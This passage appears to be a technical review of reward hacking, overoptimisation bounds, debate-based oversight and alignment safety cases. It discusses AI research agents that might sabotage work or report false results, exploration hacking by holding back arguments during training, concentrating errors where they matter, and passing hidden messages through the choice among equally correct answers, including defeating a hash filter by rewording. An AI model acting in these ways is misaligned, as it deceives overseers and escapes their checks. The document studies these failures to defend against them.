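Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound regret directly. They measure the signal's error by its root-mean-square ε on the reference policy's outputs, and compare the chosen output with those of any policy π* that developers might hope to match. The coverage coefficient C of π* equals 1 plus its χ²-divergence from the reference policy, so C is large if π* often produces outputs that are rare under the reference policy.

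By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under any policy is at most ε√C, where C is that policy's coverage coefficient. Huang and colleagues prove that regret of this order is unavoidable. For any method that uses only the signal and the reference policy, and any achievable C of at least 16, there is a case where the method's regret is at least ε√C/4 against a policy whose coverage coefficient is at most C. More computation can't reduce this lower bound, because the signal doesn't contain the missing information.

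Best-of-n can do worse. It makes each output at most n times as likely, so its own coverage coefficient is at most n and its average error at most ε√n. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its regret is at most about

C/n + ε√n,

ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term falls as more draws make a good output more likely to appear, and the second rises as they make an overrated one more likely. With the best choice of n, regret is of order ε^(2/3) for a fixed C, and Huang and colleagues construct cases in which no n does better. For ε = 0.001, that means regret of order 0.01, ten times the order of the unavoidable loss.

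Best-of-n comes close to the limit when π* makes no output more than moderately more likely than it is under the reference policy. This is true of many questions with right or wrong answers. If the reference policy answers correctly a quarter of the time, a policy that always answers correctly can make each correct answer four times as likely.

The alternative that Huang and colleagues propose, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each output the probability

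π_ref × max(0, (R̂ − λ)/β).

The parameter β controls how cautious the policy is, and the threshold λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy maximises the average signal value minus β/2 times its χ²-divergence from the reference policy. The algorithm estimates λ from one batch of draws, then accepts each output in a second batch with a probability proportional to its score above the threshold. Extra draws bring the algorithm's output distribution closer to the intended policy rather than pushing it towards the highest score. With β = ε/√C, the algorithm's regret matches the unavoidable loss up to a constant factor.

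For the coding agent, β = 3 gives a threshold of about 85.5. The pessimistic policy then delivers a complete repair 95% of the time and alters the script 5% of the time. Its true value is 95.2 however many draws it makes, compared with 36.6 for best-of-100. But at β = 0.05 it alters the script every time, and developers who don't know C and ε have to find a suitable β by experiment.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with four reward models. When the language model Phi-3-Mini answered school mathematics questions and the weakest reward model chose among 8,192 draws, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single draw. The pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%, within the margin of error. With the two strongest reward models, best-of-n raised accuracy by 12% and 13%, and the pessimistic method did about as well. Across all tasks,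 the pessimistic method was better on average, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. Theory predicts that best-of-n should do well on these tasks because their answers were either right or wrong.

*Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) gets a similar guarantee from a simpler change to best-of-n, which is to add random noise to each score before picking the highest. As the number of draws grows, the choice approaches the policy that a KL penalty would produce. Huang and colleagues had noted that a KL penalty can miss the optimal rate whatever its strength, but the newer paper's theorem assumes that the signal's errors follow a bell curve, which rules out the rare large errors that a KL penalty handles badly.

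The method can also need many draws. With rewards up to 5 and a noise scale of 1, Jain and colleagues estimate that the bound reaches its long-run rate only after about 10,000 draws. The noise is also useful because it makes it harder to work out from the system's outputs whose preferences trained the reward model.

### Stopping when the path turns

Developers can also limit optimisation by stopping it early. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use geometry to work out when to stop. They treat a policy's occupancy measure as a point in a space with one dimension for each state-action pair, and a reward function as an arrow in the same space. A policy's value depends on how far its point lies in the arrow's direction. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces.

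Training starts at a point in the solid and moves in the direction that raises the signal fastest. If the angle between the signal's arrow and the true reward's arrow is less than 90 degrees, the true value also rises at first. When the path reaches a face, it turns and follows the surface. The signal still rises, but the new direction may be more than 90 degrees from the true reward's arrow, in which case the true value falls.

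For example, suppose the angle between the signal and the true reward is 30 degrees. While the path runs at 40 degrees to the signal, it is at most 70 degrees from the true reward, so the true value keeps rising. If the path later runs at 70 degrees to the signal, it may be 100 degrees from the true reward. In that case, each unit of movement raises the signal by 0.34 and lowers the true value by 0.17.

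This leads to a stopping rule for developers who know that the angle between the training signal and the real objective is at most θ. They stop training when the path's angle to the signal exceeds 90° − θ. Until then, every step raises every reward function within θ of the signal. After that, further steps could lower at least one of them. The drawback is that training may stop while the real objective would still have improved.

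Karwowski and colleagues also measured how often the true value rises and then falls as optimisation pressure increases. They generated grid worlds, tree-shaped environments, and random environments with up to 512 states, and drew pairs of random reward functions for each. One function in each pair was the true reward, and ten mixtures of the two were proxies at increasing distances from it. They then trained policies at 27 levels of optimisation pressure. The true value rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 data points. The drops were milder for agents that gave less weight to later rewards.

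The figure shows that overoptimisation doesn't need an adversary or an elaborate loophole, since it occurred with random rewards in small environments. It isn't an estimate of how often this happens in practice, because developers don't choose their signals at random.

### What developers must know first

All the χ² bounds are weak when good behaviour is rare under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy produces a brilliant solution once in a million attempts. A policy that always produced it would have a χ² of about a million. Even with a correlation of 0.99, the bounds would guarantee an improvement only if the solution's signal value were more than 141 standard deviations above average. If the reference policy never produces the solution, the bounds don't apply.

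Huang and colleagues reply that language models often do produce good answers among their samples, which is why drawing several and choosing one helps. Developers could also optimise in rounds, using each improved policy as the next reference policy. They would have to remeasure the signal's accuracy each round, because a correlation measured on one policy's outputs may not hold on another's.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) addresses tasks for which no high-performing reference policy exists. Its method optimises the signal, collects human comparisons between the resulting behaviour and that of a mediocre reference policy, fits a correction that mainly lowers the scores of behaviour people reject, and then repeats these steps. On benchmarks designed to show reward hacking, the method matched or outperformed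 the alternatives tested and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. However, it requires changing the signal repeatedly, and its regret guarantee covers only environments with finitely many states and actions in which the true reward is a weighted sum of known features.

The bounds also depend on an estimated correlation, average error or angle. Developers can estimate the first two by sampling, but samples can miss the outputs that matter. A sample of 100 outputs from the coding agent's reference policy has a 37% chance of containing no altered script. If such a sample were otherwise typical, the estimated correlation would be 0.98 instead of 0.91. The first χ² bound would then put the loss from always altering the script at no more than about 17 points, when the actual loss is 74.

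A critic of the angle-based stopping rule argued in an online discussion that it misses the main problem, because real failures come from poor generalisation, not from approximation. In a well-known story, a government that wanted fewer snakes paid a bounty for dead ones, and people began to breed snakes. The number of dead snakes was a fair measure of success while people hunted wild ones. Once people started breeding them, the number was no longer even approximately right, so a theorem about approximately correct signals doesn't apply.

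A co-author of the paper replied that the angle gives equal weight to all states and actions, including those that people rarely reach, so two rewards can agree closely on normal behaviour and still be far apart by this measure. On this view, the snake bounty was never close to the government's objective, and a correct estimate of θ would have been large enough to stop optimisation early. The co-author conceded that many of the quantities the method needs are hard to estimate.

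The objection is weaker against the χ² bounds, which allow the signal to be completely wrong about snake farms as long as the optimised policy rarely farms snakes. The same restriction would also limit how often the policy could use an unusual strategy that worked.

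## The case for oversight procedures with proofs behind them

A guarantee can also come from the way people and AI systems produce the training signal. In the best-studied procedure, two AI systems debate an answer, and a human judge's decision about who won becomes the signal. Researchers try to prove that, under stated conditions, the rules of the debate reward right answers even when the question is too hard for the judge to answer alone.

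### Halving a dispute

Debate builds on interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier should accept true claims and, with high probability, reject false ones.

Suppose a company wants to know its total allowable expenses for the year. It has 1,024 receipts, and someone must judge whether each one is allowable. Debater A says the total is $103,000, and debater B disputes it.

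1. A states the running total after the first 512 receipts.
2. B says which half contains A's mistake.
3. A states the running total in the middle of that half, B again chooses a half, and they continue in this way.

After ten rounds, one receipt remains, along with the running totals A gave before and after it. The judge reads only that receipt and checks whether adding its amount to the earlier total gives the later one.

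If A is honest, all of A's totals are right, so the judge finds no error whichever receipt B chooses. If A's final total is wrong, B can always expose the error, provided B knows the true totals. B chooses the first half when A's middle total is wrong and the second half when it is right. The disputed stretch therefore always begins with a right total and ends with a wrong one, even when only one receipt is left, so the judge finds the error by checking that receipt.

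*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems on games of this kind. It claims, by analogy with complexity theory, that debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE if the judge runs in polynomial time. PSPACE is the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who examines an answer without a debate can settle only questions in NP.

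Debate can settle disputes about very long computations because each round halves the part in dispute. A dispute about a computation of 2^1,000 steps therefore takes only 1,000 rounds. But to choose the right half in the first round, an honest debater must know the state of the computation after 2^999 steps, which no physical computer could work out. The PSPACE result therefore assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power and never make mistakes.

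A 1992 theorem shows that a single prover can also convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. The proof uses the exact code of the computation, but human judgement is a black box, with no code to inspect, so developers can only ask people questions and record their answers. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that both this theorem and the PCP theorem fail for computations that consult such a black box. Competition between two provers avoids this problem, because the judge can ask about the one step they dispute.

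### Debaters with limited computing power

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras call a debate doubly efficient if both the honest debater and the judge can do their parts quickly. In their simplest protocol, debater A writes out the whole computation, debater B names a step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of T steps, the work required is as follows, ignoring constant factors.

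| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Honest debater's computing time | T log T |
| Judge's time | log T times the length of one question |
| Questions to human judgement | a fixed number, whatever T is |

The honest debater therefore does little more work than the computation itself requires. The dishonest debater can have unlimited computing power and still lose, because a correct record contains no wrong step to find. In the coding agent's case, B would only have to point to the altered line in the test script.

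The protocol relies on cross-examination, which lets the judge question copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other. A therefore can't change its answers to suit the step that B has challenged. Without cross-examination, the debaters can use halving instead, but the judge's time then also grows with the memory the computation uses.

People often disagree about a judgement, so the 2023 paper also covers answers that vary at random. Suppose A is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning and leaves one out because of a flaw in its methods. A must state how likely a human rater is to agree that the flaw exists, say 75%. If B challenges that estimate, the judge polls raters, and A wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

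Small errors in many such probabilities can add up, so the theorem includes a number K that measures the computation's sensitivity to them. If the probability of every judgement shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K points. The number of ratings needed is of order K², which is a substantial reduction only if K is well below √T. The constants are also large. In the printed protocol, a single challenge takes about 20 million ratings even when K is 1, although a version the researchers checked with proof-verification software has different constants.

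These theorems apply only if the debater can write out a complete argument that a person could check given enough time. For a large software change, that means documenting every piece of code in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Recursive debate avoids writing out the whole argument. Debater A splits a claim into subclaims, debater B challenges one of them, A splits that one further, and the judge decides the last subclaim. In a code review, the debaters might narrow a dispute about a whole change to the question of which version of a library the live system uses.

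In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described a way to cheat in such debates. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into subclaims so that one of them must be false, but neither side can work out which. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem, which had come up in experiments as well as in theory.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) illustrate obfuscation with prime numbers. Let x be the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that x is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater, A, claims that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals, and says that none of them contains a factor. The opposing debater, B, knows that at least one of these statements is false but cannot tell which. Whichever interval B picks, A divides it again and repeats the claim.

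If each claim has five subclaims, one of which is flawed, and B can only guess which one, B finds the flaw after five rounds in one of every 5^5 = 3,125 debates. In nearly all the others, the judge sees nothing wrong and rewards the false claim.

### Estimates in place of challenges

The 2025 paper changes the opponent's task from finding the flaw to estimating where it might be. A prover, Alice, argues for an answer, and an estimator, Bob, assigns probabilities to her claims:

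1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of answers to the subclaims. The protocol draws one combination at random and works out what it implies for the larger claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
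4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have split claims d times.
5. The judge decides the last subclaim. Alice gains or loses the difference between the judge's answer and Bob's probability, again depending on the direction she named.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so Bob loses more if he is caught late than he could have gained by lying earlier.

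For example, suppose Alice claims that all five parts of an argument hold, but one is false and neither player can tell which. There is only one round of splitting. Bob gives the whole claim a probability of zero and says that exactly one part is false, with each part equally likely to be the false one. His estimates are consistent, so Alice earns nothing in step 3. Each part has an 80% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 80% is too low, she gains 0.2 four times in five and loses 0.8 once in five. This averages zero, so Bob defeats the argument without finding its flaw.

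A dishonest Bob could give the same estimates when all five parts are true. An honest Alice would then gain 0.2 in the last step, but Bob would have denied her the reward in step 1. Whether Bob benefits from lying depends on ρ, which developers choose to match how stable they expect honest arguments to be. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

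An argument that needs all five parts has ρ = 5, because the errors could occur on different occasions and each one would overturn the conclusion. If all five parts are true but any three would be enough, the conclusion is wrong only when at least three parts are wrong at once. This happens with probability at most 5ε/3, so ρ = 5/3. The table shows Alice's average payoff for both values of ρ.

| Case | Payoff with ρ = 5 | Payoff with ρ = 5/3 |
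|---|---|---|
| True claim, Bob honest | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| True claim that needs all five parts, Bob says one is false | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| True claim that needs three of five parts, Bob says three are false | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| False claim with one hidden flaw, Bob says one part is false | 0 | 0 |

With ρ = 5/3, Bob gains by rejecting the true claim that needs all five parts, since he pays Alice 0.20 instead of 0.36. The protocol is then safe but not useful for that argument. With ρ = 5, he pays more by lying than by being honest, but the reward for a true claim, 1/ρ^(d+1), is much smaller. After five rounds of splitting, it would be 1/15,625, compared with about 1/21 with ρ = 5/3.

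Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected their definition of stability in July 2026. The first version used conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. The corrected version, described above, uses each subclaim's overall probability of error.

### What the theorem bounds

The main theorem has one part about honest provers and one about dishonest ones. If an honest prover can answer every subclaim and keep the argument ρ-stable, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however powerful the estimator is. For any prover, honest or not, there is also an estimator who holds her average payoff to

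(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator gets more computing power. This second part doesn't require stability, so an obfuscated argument can't raise the limit.

A second theorem uses these payoffs to bound the prover's error rate. It assumes an equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy, the estimator gives his best reply, and neither could gain more than a small amount by changing. For a chosen number ε, the prover then answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. Measured in units of 1/ρ^(d+1), an honest prover can earn at least 1 − 2ε, while a prover who is wrong on a fraction w of the questions can earn at most about 1 − w + ε. The equilibrium allows another 2ε of slack, so w is below 5ε.

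The conditions are strict. With ε = 1%, ρ = 5/3 and five rounds of splitting, a guarantee that more than 95% of answers are right requires the prover to be able to answer every subclaim on all but one question in about 2,100, and the argument must be stable equally often. Training must also bring each player's payoff within about 0.0005 of the best it could get. With ρ = 5, the permitted exceptions fall to one question in 1.6 million.

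The estimator's size is of order q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where n is the question's length. With five subclaims per round, the example above gives about 19 trillion times n, ignoring an unstated constant. The judge still answers only one question, but the AI system does far more work than writing out all 3,125 parts of the argument would take. Each further round multiplies the estimator's size by about 2.8 and the number of parts by 5, so by this formula the protocol takes less work than writing out the argument only when the argument is extremely long. In general, the protocol can take less work only if ρ is below the square root of q.

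The proof also doesn't provide a way to build the estimator. It starts with equal probabilities for all answers and looks for any test, based on the prover's abilities, that can tell these probabilities from the truth. It adjusts the probabilities to defeat that test and repeats until no such test is left. The number of adjustments is limited, so a suitable estimator exists. But each adjustment uses the true answers, which would take exponential time to find. AISI suspects that the exponential time is unavoidable in general and has asked researchers for assumptions under which a polynomial-time method would work.

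The theorem limits the share of wrong yes-or-no answers, over a given distribution of questions, once training has reached equilibrium. An answer is wrong if it differs from the one that complete human checking would support. If the people who check are systematically mistaken, the trained system can be equally mistaken and still satisfy the guarantee. The limit also does not account for how much harm each error does. If no wrong answer can lose more than 100 points, an error rate of 5% limits the average loss to 5 points. If a single error can do unlimited harm, the theorem sets no limit on the average loss.

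### From a theorem to a safety case

In a safety case, developers set out their reasons and evidence for believing that a system will not cause serious harm where they plan to use it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what else developers would have to show before they could rely on debate. Their example is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developers would have to defend four claims:

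1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At such an equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during deployment.
4. The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

The theorem on prover-estimator debate supports only the second claim, and only in part. Recursive argument may be a poor way to reach some truths, such as a researcher's sense of which experiments are promising. A debater could also use a word in different senses in different subclaims, so that each subclaim is true but the conclusion is false. Cross-examination would penalize this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

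Buhl and colleagues had only weak evidence for the first claim. Fast algorithms find equilibria in games small enough to list in a table, but debate between language models is a far larger game, and training may stop at a strategy that is better only than similar strategies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest judging success by the prover's average payoff, which should be low if the prover answers wrongly. This test is reliable only if the estimator is strong, since a weak one would also let a dishonest prover get a high payoff. They therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover.

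### Debaters that hold back

Training reinforces the arguments that debaters actually use. A model could deliberately hide a good counterargument from developers by never using it during training, a behavior researchers call exploration hacking. Its results might then stop improving, which would look like an equilibrium even though a better strategy was available.

Buhl and colleagues propose several ways to detect exploration hacking. Developers could freeze the prover and keep training the estimator against it. If the prover's payoff hardly falls, the estimator probably had no strong replies in reserve. They could also draw many answers from a trusted model and keep the best to estimate how much reward more exploration should have found. Buhl and colleagues expect that developers will also need to examine the model's internal workings, and they describe the lack of a reliable method as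 a major gap. AISI has asked for a protocol that prevents exploration hacking by design, perhaps by letting debaters propose extensions to answers that are correct but incomplete.

### Where the errors fall

UK AISI's alignment team warns that a low error rate may offer little protection against a capable model that can choose when to fail. Learning theory usually treats errors as randomly distributed over the data, but a model with harmful goals could concentrate its errors in the cases where they matter most.

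Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in each research project, an average of 5% of its actions are bad, and it needs 40 bad actions to sabotage a project. If bad actions were independent, the chance of 40 or more in one project would be less than one in a trillion. But an agent that behaved perfectly in three projects out of four and took 40 bad actions in the fourth would also average 5%. From the average alone, we can conclude only that at most a quarter of projects can be sabotaged.

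The safety case therefore depends on a setting in which a few bad actions can't do much damage. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out an output such as a research paper. Developers then reset the datacentre so that errors can't build up across projects. A separately trained checker debates the paper several times, and developers use the paper only if the checker finds it true every time.

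Training also continues during deployment, to stop the agent drifting away from honest behaviour in unfamiliar situations. If one decision can cost at most c and the agent makes k decisions between updates, Buhl and colleagues suggest that the total loss over T decisions would be of order

c·k·√T + c·ε·T.

As training continues and T grows, the first term becomes negligible per decision, but the second stays at cε per decision. The second term comes from errors that remain even at equilibrium.

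None of this covers settings where a single mistake could be catastrophic. Buhl and colleagues suggest having the agent generate many candidate actions and debating them before it acts. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* asks whether developers could restrict what a system can do when it errs. Both are research proposals, and Buhl and colleagues conclude that the safety case as a whole is not strong with current techniques.

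*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally, arguing that they depart from practice in established safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, while alignment researchers have mostly used safety cases to justify a system after it has been developed.

### Many right answers

A model can also do harm without giving a wrong answer. Many requests, such as writing a program or suggesting a research plan, have many acceptable answers. If the signal scores them all equally, a model can choose among them to serve a different goal. It could pick correct code that will be easier to attack later, or use its wording to pass hidden messages to other copies of itself. Choosing one of 1,024 equally good answers can convey ten bits. AISI calls this the exploitable search problem, after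 work by Pfau and Irving in 2025.

Every answer the model gives is correct, but the signal leaves out a difference that affects R*, such as how easily someone could attack the code. An error rate of zero would therefore not solve the problem. Debaters could raise such a difference only if the question under debate included it.

The proposed remedy is to make the model choose among good answers at random, so that it can't favour a hidden aim. UK AISI's team lists training methods that might do this, including rewards for varied outputs and the KL penalty. Another idea is to accept only answers whose text gives a particular value under a fixed hash function. But if one text in 1,024 passes, the model can reword its preferred answer until a version passes, which takes about a thousand tries. AISI notes that the restriction would have to apply to the substance of an answer rather than its wording,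 and nobody has shown how to do that.

### Checking one system without an opponent

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects that debate assumes two systems of equal ability, one of which tells the truth. The objection about ability is weaker against doubly-efficient debate, where the honest side can beat an opponent with unlimited computing power. But every debate theorem needs an incentive for honesty, and developers can't assume that one of their models will be honest.

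Chen and colleagues therefore return to a single prover. No such proof system can work for every computation that uses human judgement, since the final answer might depend on every judgement being right, and the verifier would then have to check them all. They prove that a single-prover system can work for computations whose output stays the same when a small share of the judgements change.

For example, suppose a conclusion rests on 1,024 human judgements and would survive errors in up to 5% of them. A dishonest prover must falsify more than 5% to change the conclusion, so a verifier who checks 90 judgements at random has about a 99% chance of finding at least one false one. The full protocol is more complicated because later questions may depend on earlier answers, so the prover must send short numerical summaries of all the answers at the start. These stop it from changing the answers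 to suit the verifier's checks.

If the source of answers can be written as a low-degree polynomial, the verifier needs to consult it only once, provided that the prover has limited computing power. A large database can be converted into this form, but nobody has shown that human judgement can be.

In the expenses example, one false receipt can change the exact total. A spot check of 90 random receipts would probably miss it, but two debaters can isolate it in ten rounds. Chen and colleagues suggest making computations more robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. That protects against a careless rater, but it doesn't help when the outcome depends on a single item. Their own opening example is a long legal contract, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras mention cases in which one misplaced comma cost millions of dollars.

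## Does accuracy on past data survive optimisation?

Developers can measure a signal's accuracy on outputs that people have already judged. An optimiser then looks for outputs that score higher than any of those. Some researchers expect a well-trained signal to stay mostly accurate on the new outputs, and others doubt it. The sharpest results come from work on the more general problem of how well anyone can optimise an unknown function after learning it from examples.

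### What a learner can promise

A class of functions is PAC (probably approximately correct) learnable if a learner that sees enough random examples will, with high probability, predict the function well on new examples from the same distribution. The number of examples needed must grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For functions that assign a value to every set of items, researchers use a variant called PMAC (probably mostly approximately correct), which requires the prediction to be within a fixed factor of the true value on all but a small share of sets. For example, the prediction might have to be within 1% of the true value on 99% of sets, but could be wrong by any amount on the rest.

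Balkanski and colleagues asked whether this kind of accuracy is enough for optimisation. Their optimiser receives random sets and the true value of each, has unlimited computing time, and must choose a set of at most k items. It succeeds if its set is worth at least a constant fraction of the best such set. It has to succeed on only one distribution of examples, which its designer may choose. They don't require success on every distribution because one distribution always returns the empty set, which reveals nothing about the other sets.

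Balkanski and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee a constant fraction of the optimum for coverage functions from polynomially many examples, whatever distribution the examples are drawn from. This holds even though earlier work had shown that coverage functions are PMAC learnable on every distribution, to any constant accuracy, and the greedy algorithm reaches 1 − 1/e of the optimum when it can evaluate any set. With n items, no algorithm can guarantee a fraction better than 2^(−Ω(√log n)), where Ω means "at least some constant times". If that constant were 1, the limit would be 1/16 for 65,536 items, and it falls slowly towards zero as n grows.

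*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the exponent as √n instead of √log n. This far stricter limit cannot be right, because Balkanski and colleagues also give an algorithm that achieves roughly n^(−1/4) for a broader class of functions.

### Files that look alike in every record

A simplified version of the construction shows how good predictions can be useless for optimisation. Suppose a team has ten folders of 100 test files each and time to run 100 files. In one folder, every file tests a different feature, so running that whole folder tests 100 features. In each of the other nine, all the files test the same feature. The team has records of past runs, each listing the files run and the total number of features tested.

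If no past run included two files from the same folder, the total in every record equals the number of folders represented. A model that predicts this number is right on every record. But it predicts 1 for the good folder, which is worth 100, and the records give no information about which folder is good. Whichever 100 files the team picks, it will test at most 19 features on average over the ten folders that could be the good one. With 100 folders of 10,000 files each and time to run 10,000 files, the average would be at most 2% of the optimum.

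Larger runs would reveal which folder is good, because two files from a bad folder test fewer features than two from the good one. Balkanski and colleagues prevented this in two ways. They designed good and bad groups whose values are identical until a set contains more than about log log n items from one group. If items are assigned to groups at random, a sample below a certain size almost never contains that many. For larger samples, they added masking items. They cut every feature into n^(3/5) equal slices, and each masking item covers one randomly chosen slice of every feature. A large sample contains enough masking items to cover everything, so its value is the same whichever group is good. Choosing masking items doesn't help the optimiser, because its budget of about n^(2/5) items covers at most a fraction n^(−1/5) of the total.

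The proof then has three steps:

1. For any fixed set, a random assignment of items to groups almost certainly gives a value that doesn't depend on which group is good.
2. The chance of an exception shrinks faster than any power of n. Some assignment therefore works for all of the polynomially many samples at once.
3. With that assignment, the optimiser makes the same choice whichever group is good, and for at least one of the groups the choice is poor.

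The optimiser may even have information about which items belong together, as the team does from its folders. The only information it lacks is which group is good, and more computing time cannot provide that. This version of the proof needs exponentially many features and gives a limit of about n^(−1/5). A more elaborate version uses polynomially many features and gives the limit with √log n.

The theorem concerns a fixed set of records. If the team could choose its own runs, it could try two files from each folder and find the good one in at most ten runs. The result therefore applies most directly to developers who train a reward model once on stored ratings, and much less to those who keep collecting ratings of whatever the optimiser finds.

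### Losses measured in points

Two companion results concern additive loss, so they don't depend on where zero is set.

*Minimizing a Submodular Function from Samples* (Balkanski and Singer, 2017) studies functions with diminishing returns and values between 0 and 1. Fast algorithms can minimise such functions exactly if they can query them. For one class of these functions, a learner can also predict values with arbitrarily small average error. But no algorithm with only polynomially many samples can guarantee a loss noticeably below 1/2 when minimising them.

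Choosing between the empty set and the full set by coin flip gives an expected value within 1/2 of the minimum, without using any data. Diminishing returns imply that the values of these two sets sum to at most the value of any set S plus the value of its complement. If S is the minimiser, its complement has value at most 1, so the average of the two sets' values is at most (minimum + 1)/2, which is at most 1/2 above the minimum. In the worst case, then, samples that are enough for accurate predictions barely help in finding the minimum.

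Convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have no misleading local minima, are about the easiest functions to minimise. In *The Sample Complexity of Optimizing a Convex Function* (2017), Balkanski and Singer proved that even for these, a non-trivial guarantee can require a number of samples exponential in the number of dimensions, although the functions are PAC learnable. According to Qian and colleagues, the cause is the same as for coverage. The position of the minimum depends on a hidden partition of the dimensions, and samples almost never reveal the part that matters. Balkanski and Singer also found classes of convex functions and distributions for which polynomially many samples are enough.

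### Small errors that remove the structure

Even when developers can query the signal on any output, a small error can remove the structure that a fast algorithm needs. As described earlier, Horel and Singer proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee a constant fraction of the best achievable value for functions with diminishing returns over n items if the worst-case relative error is just above 1/√n. They proved the same for coverage functions, which have more structure, with errors just above n^(−1/3). With a million items, these thresholds are 0.1% and 1%.

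Greedy selection of k items is sensitive to errors of about 1/k of the total value, because each item adds only about that share. With ten items, a typical gain is a tenth of the final value or less, so a 10% error in the total can put a useless item ahead of a good one.

In *Submodular Optimization under Noise*, Hassidim and Singer (2016) distinguish two kinds of error. If an adversary can shift each value by up to a fixed percentage, no algorithm choosing from n items can guarantee much more than 1/√n of the optimum without exponentially many queries. Trying every possible set would still work, but choosing 10 items from 100 this way takes 17 trillion evaluations. Unlike in the folder example, the necessary information is available, but using it takes too much computation.

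The outcome is very different if each set's error is an independent random draw. Hassidim and Singer assume that querying the same set again returns the same error, so their algorithm averages over similar sets instead. To evaluate a candidate item, it sets aside a small group of other items and adds the candidate to the current selection together with every subset of that group. With ten items set aside, averaging over the 1,024 subsets reduces independent errors of 10% to about 0.3%. For budgets of more than two items, the method gets arbitrarily close to the usual 1 − 1/e.

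These guarantees hold only for very large problems. To come within 0.1 of 1 − 1/e, the algorithm for large budgets needs a budget of at least 3,168 × log log n/0.1². For n = 1 million items, that is about 830,000, using natural logarithms.

The independence assumption matters more. Hassidim and Singer can relax it for sets that differ in only a few items, but the impossibility result returns when errors can be correlated arbitrarily. If a reward model overrates every answer written in a confident tone, averaging over similar confident answers does not remove the error. Singer and Vondrák's *Information-theoretic lower bounds for convex optimization with erroneous oracles* reports similarly severe limits for minimising convex functions when every reported value may be slightly wrong.

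### Reward models with low average error

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a low enough average error in a learned reward model guarantees that the resulting policy has low regret. But for any fixed level of error, however low, some realistic data distributions still allow the reward model to produce a policy with high regret, which the paper calls error-regret mismatch.

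The coding agent example illustrates both halves of this result. Altered test scripts make up 1% of the reference policy's outputs and are worth 100 points less than a complete repair. A maximiser would choose the altered script only if the signal misjudged the two outcomes by a total of at least 100 points. Overrating the script by the full 100 points does this with the least average error, adding one point to the average. Any signal with an average error below one point is therefore safe from this failure.

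More generally, if every output has a probability of at least p in the data, regret is at most the average error divided by p. This is because regret is at most the sum of the errors on the chosen output and the best one, and these two errors contribute at least p times their sum to the average. But p is extremely small for long outputs. If each word in a 200-word answer had a one in three chance of being the next word, the whole answer would have a probability of about 10^(−95). With p that small, no achievable average error is low enough to give a useful bound.

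A training signal can have low average error on past data and still lead optimisation to harmful outputs if those outputs are rare in the data. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and harmful outputs make up less than a share ε of the data. A signal that gives every harmful output full marks and scores everything else correctly then has an average error below ε. Collecting different data may only change which failures are rare. If there are 1,000 separate ways to fail, at least one makes up no more than 0.1% of any dataset.

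Fluri and colleagues found that similar problems persist when developers penalise departures from the reference policy. When scores are bounded, however, a KL penalty does limit how much more likely any output can become. If the penalty is τ times the KL divergence, as in Liu and colleagues' work, the best policy multiplies each output's reference probability by a factor proportional to exp(R̂/τ). If scores always lie between 0 and 100 and τ is 10, no output can become more than e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely. Harmful outputs that appear once in a million reference outputs could therefore make up at most 2.2% of the new policy's outputs.

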